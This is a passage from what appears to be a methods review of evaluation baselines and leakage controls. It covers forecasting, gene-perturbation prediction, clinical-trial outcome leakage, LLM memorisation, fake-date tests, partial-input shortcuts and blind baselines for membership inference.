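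Testing market timing and stock picking separately is often more informative. The Henriksson–Merton test can test for market timing using one call per day, such as whether the model predicts a rise for most stocks. The daily rank correlations then test for stock picking.

### Predicting the effects of switching off a gene

Biologists have met the same problem in experiments that alter one gene at a time, for example by switching it off, and then measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. A model has to predict how the cell will respond to an alteration, called a perturbation, that was not in its training data.

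According to *CellxPert* (2026), most benchmarks measure the response as each gene's average activity in perturbed cells minus its average in untreated control cells, then correlate the predicted and real changes across genes. But perturbed cells differ from controls in some of the same ways whichever gene the researchers altered, perhaps because many perturbations put cells under stress. This shared change is equivalent to a market-wide fall.

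The matching null baseline predicts the average training response no matter which gene the researchers altered. As *OCCAM* (2026) describes, the baseline averages the changes over all the training perturbations, weighting each equally, and adds the result to the control cells.

Simple baselines of this sort have been hard to beat. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders reported in *Nature Methods* in 2025 that deep-learning models did not yet outperform simple linear baselines. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) recounts that a linear model could match or outperform them on perturbations held out from training, and that broader benchmarks have since given much the same result. Also in 2025, Viñas Torné and colleagues found that even the average response could match or beat well-known deep models. They proposed Systema, an evaluation method that measures each response relative to the average perturbed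 cell instead of the control cells, much as a stock's return can be measured relative to the market.

To see why the reference matters, suppose the common change and the change specific to each perturbation have equal variance across genes and are uncorrelated. One predictor always gives the common change. A second predictor adds a specific change for each perturbation, with the right variance but a correlation of only 0.3 with the true specific change.

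| Predictor | Correlation, relative to controls | Correlation, relative to the average perturbed cell |
|---|---|---|
| Common change only | 0.71 | none |
| Common change plus a weak specific prediction | 0.65 | 0.30 |

When responses are measured relative to controls, the predictor that ignores the specific perturbation scores better. The second predictor scores worse because its perturbation-specific changes are too large for how accurate they are, just as probabilities that vary too much can score worse than the base rate. Failing to beat the average response is therefore good evidence that a model's predictions are not useful as they stand, but weak evidence that the model has learned nothing about individual genes.

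Later work has shifted the debate towards the choice of metric. According to Jonnalagedda and colleagues, simple baselines matched the deep models until a 2026 study by Miller (not the Miller who wrote about error bars) recalibrated the metrics against positive and negative controls. *Diversity by Design* (2025) also links better predictions to well-calibrated metrics and to reducing mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same answer for everything. *CellxPert* reports that its model explains more of the specific response than earlier baselines when measured with Systema. The early results therefore don't show that deep models can't do this task, but a paper on any new model should report the model's score relative to both references, as *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) does.

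The baselines' names can be confusing. In *CellxPert*, the "perturbed mean" is the average over all perturbations. In *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts*, "Perturb Mean" depends on the perturbation, and the paper treats it as a strong upper bound when a perturbation has similar effects in different cell types. *OCCAM* calls a similar baseline "transfer". It copies the measured effect of the same perturbation from other cell types, so it uses the perturbation-specific information that the average response lacks.

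### Questions that depend on one election

Forecasting tournaments can have the same problem. Suppose 40 questions, about appointments, taxes and treaties, will all resolve "yes" if one candidate wins an election and "no" otherwise. One forecaster gives the candidate a 70% chance and answers 70% to every question, while another answers 30%. If the candidate wins, the first forecaster has a Brier score of 0.09 on each of the 40 questions and the second has 0.49.

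The forecasters disagreed about only one event, so a paired sign-flip test should flip the signs of all 40 differences together. That leaves two possible arrangements and a p-value of 0.5. Treating the questions as independent would instead give a p-value of less than one in a trillion.

Real questions are seldom linked this tightly, but even a moderate link greatly reduces the information in a test. Suppose a test has 50 questions. Forty depend partly on the election, and the correlation between any two of their scores is 0.5. The other ten are independent. The simple average of all 50 scores is only as precise as an average of three independent questions, because the election questions dominate it. Averaging the 40 election questions into one item, and then averaging that item with the other ten, raises the precision to that of about 11.5 independent questions. Giving correlated questions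 less weight, or leaving some out, can therefore make a test more precise.

Researchers should form these groups before they know the outcomes, because it is easy to find a common cause afterwards for any set of questions the predictor did badly on. Grouping by date is a simple start. Murphy's 400 questions came from only two dates, and the agent led on market questions for only one of them, which is a reason to add more dates as well as more questions.

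The 40 election questions can still test other knowledge. If some of them resolve "yes" and others "no" after the candidate wins, the AUROC within the group shows whether the forecaster knew which promises the new government was more likely to keep. Having picked the winner doesn't improve that score.

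## Leaks, memory and shortcuts that these baselines miss

Suppose a language model answers 200 yes-or-no questions about past events, half of which happened. It remembers 60 of the outcomes from its training data and guesses the rest at random, so it gets about 60 + 70 = 130 right, or 65%. The majority baseline and the model's shuffled predictions both get 50%, and the binomial p-value is below 0.0001. On questions about the future, the model would get 50%.

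The tests have worked correctly, because these predictions are related to the outcomes, and the source of the information doesn't affect the result. Shuffling within dates doesn't help, because the model has memorised individual items. A randomised-label control also can't detect a model that learned to get the answer from one of its inputs.

Even a small amount of leakage can make a model look skilled. If a model has memorized a fraction m of the outcomes and predicts a fraction a of the rest correctly, its accuracy is m + (1 − m)a. With a = 0.5, memorizing one outcome in ten raises accuracy from 50% to 55%, which would look like valuable skill in a stock trader.

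### A field that records the outcome

An input that looks like ordinary background information can leak the outcome. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) tested whether models can predict which late-stage cancer trials will stop early. The test set had 675 trials from the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, 75% of which ran to completion. The baseline was a sum of small decision trees, trained on 1,691 earlier trials using fields such as sponsor type, number of treatment groups and enrolment.

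After a trial ends, its registry entry gives the number of patients who actually enrolled. Trials that stop early usually enrol fewer patients than planned, so enrolment can hint at early stopping even though it looks like a design feature. The registry keeps every version of every record, so Fezzi could compare the planned and actual numbers.

| What ranks the trials | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Planned enrolment | 0.455 |
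| Actual enrolment | 0.659 |
| Actual enrolment divided by planned | 0.755 |
| Decision trees, all fields | 0.716 |
| Decision trees, planned instead of actual enrolment | 0.566 |
| Decision trees, no enrolment | 0.556 |

About three quarters of the trees' lead over 0.5 came from enrolment, a field that records the outcome. This leak made the language models' lead over the trees look too small. With enrolment included, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led the trees by only 0.05, which chance could explain. Without it, the lead was 0.16, because the trees had relied on the field much more than DeepSeek had. If only the language models had received the field, the leak would have exaggerated their lead instead.

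When a registry keeps its history, researchers can easily check for this kind of leak by downloading the first version of each record and scoring the model again. Here, apart from enrolment, later edits made almost no difference to the language models' scores.

Related items can leak too. A model that used only the text of the records scored 0.58 to 0.60, but it scored 0.667 when Fezzi cross-validated it on the test trials with random folds. The random folds put trials of the same drug programme on both sides of the split, so one trial's outcome helped to predict another's. Keeping all of a programme's trials in one fold prevents this.

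### Outcomes the model may remember

Even without enrolment, Claude Opus 5.5 had an AUROC of 0.899. To find out how much of this could be memory, Fezzi gave the models each trial's design without its title, registry number or enrolment, and asked for the registry number, which cannot be worked out from the design. Claude gave the exact eight-digit number for 69% of the trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek for 46% and Gemini 3.6 Flash for 43%. Asking the models whether they recognised a trial was useless, because they answered yes for 89% to 99% of them.

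The models also recalled outcomes, though imperfectly. DeepSeek's definite answers were right 72% of the time, no better than always answering "completed". But ranking the trials by the recalled outcomes gave AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.82, so the recall was still informative. When the prompt contained only a trial's number and title, every model's AUROC was within 0.016 of its score with the full design.

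A common check for memory is to see whether a model does worse on recent items. Fezzi grouped the trials by the year when their results appeared in the registry. Without enrolment, Claude's AUROC fell only from 0.915 in the oldest group to 0.886 in the newest. The trees, which have no memory of the trials, fell from 0.789 to 0.550 with enrolment included. Claude's small drop doesn't rule out memory, because none of the groups was really unseen. Every trial had reached its main completion date before Claude's training data ended in June 2026, and Claude could name 66% of the trials even in the newest group. The trees declined because, in the newest group, the trials that stopped early had run longer and enrolled more patients, so enrolment no longer revealed the outcome.

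A better test uses outcomes from after the training cutoff. Fezzi found 136 trials whose status first became final after GPT-5.5's cutoff of 1 December 2025. Claude had the highest AUROC on these trials, at 0.722 (95% interval 0.64 to 0.80), and GPT-5.5 had 0.647. The intervals for Gemini and DeepSeek included 0.5. Claude led the decision trees by 0.156, but the interval for that lead just included zero.

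Claude could have seen the outcomes of 93 of the 136 trials, because they became final before its cutoff, which is later than GPT-5.5's. If memory explained Claude's lead over GPT-5.5, the lead should be largest on those trials. It was 0.01 on them and 0.24 on the 43 that neither model could have seen. This is evidence against memory, but only nine of the 43 trials stopped early, so the 0.24 is very uncertain. The fall from 0.899 to 0.722 is also hard to interpret, because the newer trials differ from the older ones and may be harder to predict.

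### A blinded test of news trading

Researchers can leak information as well, by choosing models or filters after seeing the test results. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, designed a protocol called OLIVIA to prevent this and other leaks in tests of whether language models can predict share returns from news. It has six safeguards:

- The researchers lock away the test outcomes and open them once.
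- Every input carries the time when it became public, and the model sees only what was public at the time of the forecast.
- Software removes company names, people, dates and price moves from the news.
- The researchers choose models and thresholds on validation data only.
- They freeze the analysis plan and code by recording a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the files.
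- They log every variant they try and every look at the test data.

The main model, Laya-Fin, learned from news and returns from July 2024 to June 2025. Each morning it forecast how shares in the S&P 500 would perform relative to the market and their sector. The average daily rank correlation between its forecasts and the actual moves was 0.055 in the first validation quarter and 0.065 in the second. In the blinded test, from January to July 2026, it was 0.020 (t = 1.7). No trading strategy in the plan survived costs and a correction for the 545 variants in the log.

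The fall from 0.065 to 0.020 is about twice its standard error, so the signal probably weakened, but the test doesn't show that it vanished. Some decline was likely anyway, because the researchers had chosen Laya-Fin for its high score in the second validation quarter. After opening the test data, they found that the signal had held up on days when companies reported earnings, and they treat this finding as a lead for future work.

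The protocol also exposed a timing problem. Forecasts from three commercial models had daily correlations of 0.074 to 0.077 with the move from the previous close to the opening price, but about zero with the move after the opening. The models read the news at 9:15 in the morning, but early trading starts at 4:00, so part of the move they seemed to predict had already happened. Someone who bought at the opening price would have earned nothing from the forecasts.

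Removing names did not make the companies anonymous. Dehkordi and colleagues gave models 400 masked news summaries, each with four candidate companies from the same sector and size group. The commercial models picked the right company 62% to 74% of the time. The baseline was 28% rather than 25%, because a company with more news is a slightly better guess even if the guesser hasn't read the summary. If the researchers had drawn the three wrong candidates at random, such a guess would have been right 36% of the time.

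A model can recognise a company without remembering its returns. Restoring the names hardly changed the correlation with returns for the model that was best at recognising companies (0.029 with names, 0.026 with masks). The untuned version of Laya, which recognised only 32% of the companies, showed the same split at the opening price. Both results suggest that memory played little part, but neither rules it out. The lock hid the test outcomes only from the researchers. The models all came out after the test period ended and may have learned from text about it. The researchers plan a further test on news published after the models' release.

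### Changing the date

Economists testing a language model on past data often tell it to ignore everything after a certain date. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, checked whether models can follow that instruction. They gave a model the US interest rate, economic growth and inflation on a past date and asked it to forecast one of the three a year ahead. Apart from the figures supplied, they told it to use no knowledge from the three years before that date or from any time after it. A second prompt gave the same figures and instruction but dated the figures to early 2030.

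A model that relied only on the figures and older knowledge should give the same distribution of forecasts for both dates. Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 forecasts from each prompt and compared the two distributions with a permutation test on the largest gap between their cumulative curves. They repeated this for 80 dates from 2005 to 2025 with three open-weight models from 2025: Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1.

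All three models failed for all three variables, with p-values of at most 0.008 after a Bonferroni correction for the 80 dates. The differences were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. When given the figures for November 2008, the models usually described a recession and forecast lower values than when the same figures were dated 2030. When given the figures for May 2021, they described a recovery from the pandemic and forecast higher growth.

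Failing the test doesn't prove that a model used the outcome it was forecasting. Kimi-K2 often mentioned events that the prompt had told it to ignore, but these happened before November 2008, and a real forecaster at the time would have known about them. Direct references to later events were rare in the answers that Eliseev and Seleznev read. A second version of the test allowed knowledge up to the date of the forecast, and all three models failed that too. Their knowledge of the period could explain this failure without any leak from the future. That knowledge still makes past accuracy a poor guide to future accuracy, because a model has no such background knowledge of events after its training unless someone supplies it.

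A model might also react to the date itself. To check this, the researchers varied the fake date across years up to 2035. Most of the differences were small, although some of Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season. This supports their reading of the main result, but the test measures only whether forecasts change with the date, not how much accuracy a model gains from hindsight. A model that passes may still have used later information in both prompts.

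### Baselines that see part of the item

A model can get the right answer from information that is legitimately available but has little to do with the skill under test. Researchers look for such shortcuts with a partial-input baseline. They remove part of every item, train a new model on what remains and measure how well it does.

A well-known early case comes from natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model on the hypotheses alone. It beat the majority baseline on six of ten datasets. On SNLI, the largest, it got 69.0% right, compared with 34.3% for the majority baseline. Much of the model's success is explained by how people wrote the sentences. As *Annotation Artifacts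 in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes, crowd workers often made a contradiction by adding a negation, so the word "not" was a clue to the label.

Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer when given the options but not the question.

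| Benchmark | Chance | Options only | Skill score against chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |

MMLU-Pro has more options than MMLU, which should make guessing harder. But a language model wrote many of the extra wrong answers, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that this made the right ones easier to spot.

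These scores show that clues exist, not that other models use them. Without the extra training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Models can also succeed without the question by using knowledge and reasoning rather than shortcuts. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the options alone and read samples of their reasoning. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a school science test. Some models picked the odd one out, but others recalled facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been. On ARC, the questions that models inferred matched the originals 83% of the time when the models answered correctly, compared with 9% when they answered wrongly.

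Such a model may be using knowledge that the test is meant to measure, or it may remember the question. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of hidden medical questions from their four answer options. Models that reconstructed more questions also scored higher on the ordinary test, but questions that are easy to answer are also easier to reconstruct, so this doesn't show how much the models relied on memory.

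For questions about images, the simplest check is to remove the image. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 49% to 60% without the images and 57% to 94% with them, so a score of 57% is no evidence that a model used the images. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), by contrast, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6% without the image or video. It passed only four of the 522 tasks in all three attempts under that condition, so guessing from the text explains little of its 53.6% score.

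Removing an input shows how well one model does without it, but not how well the best possible guesser would do. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) calculated that upper limit in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, for a test of whether models can read a ruler in a video. They relabelled the ruler so that its marks stood for the true distance, half of it or double, with equal numbers of each. A model that ignores the ruler can match at most one of the three versions on average, so its expected score is at most one third. This holds if the right answers are too far apart for one reply to count as correct for two versions, and if nothing else in the item reveals the version. When the versions aren't equally common, the limit is the share of the most common one, as for the majority baseline. The three models tested scored at or near zero, because they tended to give round numbers that matched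 none of the versions.

Sometimes the way people assigned the labels creates the shortcut. Some benchmarks ask a model to find the step where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), replaying the attempts confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures on one such benchmark, τ-bench. Most of the other labels mark the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step does very well. On the confirmed failures alone, rules based on position performed close to chance. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes how to test whether a model relies on such a clue by moving the clue, leaving the error in place, and checking whether the model's answer changes.

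### When a weak partial-input result misleads

It is tempting to conclude that a dataset has no shortcuts if a partial-input baseline scores no better than chance. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed why this is wrong by hiding a code in pairs of sentences. They put one code word in each sentence, and only the pair of words revealed the label:

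| First sentence | Second has B | Second has D | Second has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has A | implies | neither | contradicts |
| Has C | contradicts | implies | neither |
| Has E | neither | contradicts | implies |

Each code word appears equally often with every label, so it doesn't help a model that sees only one sentence, but a model that sees both can get every answer right from the code words alone, without understanding either sentence.

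Real datasets can contain shortcuts that a partial-input baseline misses. On SNLI, a model got 70.1% right from the second sentence alone and 74.6% when Feng and colleagues added just the last noun of the first sentence. With that noun, the model solved 15% of the items it could not solve from the second sentence alone. For example, given "camera" and "The young boy is crying", it answered "contradicts", probably because people near cameras in the training data were usually smiling. A partial-input baseline can therefore reveal a shortcut, but its failure rules out only the shortcuts that this baseline could have found.

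### Blind baselines for membership inference

A membership inference attack predicts whether a text was in a model's training data. People use these attacks to look for copyrighted books or leaked test questions. Testing an attack requires some texts that were in the training data and some that were not. For large language models, researchers have often collected the second group later, from a different period or source.

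In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built baselines that never use the model. One dataset, WikiMIA, takes its training texts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its other texts from pages about events after the start of 2023. With false alarms limited to 5%, the best published attack identified 43.2% of the training texts. A rule that used only the dates in each text identified 52.3%, and a classifier that used word counts identified 94.7%.

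The blind baselines beat the best reported attacks on all eight datasets in the study, sometimes narrowly. On one set of research papers, where the two groups were only a month apart, the blind baseline scored 2.7% and the best attack 2.5%. The attacks may still extract something from the models, but results on these datasets can't establish whether they do, because an attack could succeed just by distinguishing old texts from new ones.

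The best remedy is to divide the texts at random before training. *CheckMIABench* (2026) instead uses models with public training data, saved checkpoints and a known training order, so it can compare texts a model had already been trained on at a given checkpoint with similar texts that came later. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matches the two groups on quality, date and vocabulary, and adds a deliberately mismatched version to measure how much the differences matter. But *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026), a review of the field, found that many studies still rely on texts collected after training.

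### Which control catches which fault

| Fault | Control | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An input records the outcome | Use each field as it stood at the time of the forecast | Clues in free text |
| Related items in training and test sets | Keep each group on one side of the split | Links nobody knows about |
| The model remembers outcomes | Test on outcomes after its training cutoff | Little in a small test set |
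| The model recognises masked items | Ask it to identify them, and compare with an informed guess | Whether it remembers the outcomes |
| The model ignores an instruction to forget | Change the date and keep the figures | Hindsight that affects both versions |
| Researchers fit their choices to the test | Freeze the plan and open the test data once | The model's own memory |
| Part of the item gives away the answer | Partial-input baseline | Clues that need both parts |
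| Members and non-members differ in other ways | Blind baseline, then a random split | Differences the baseline can't detect |
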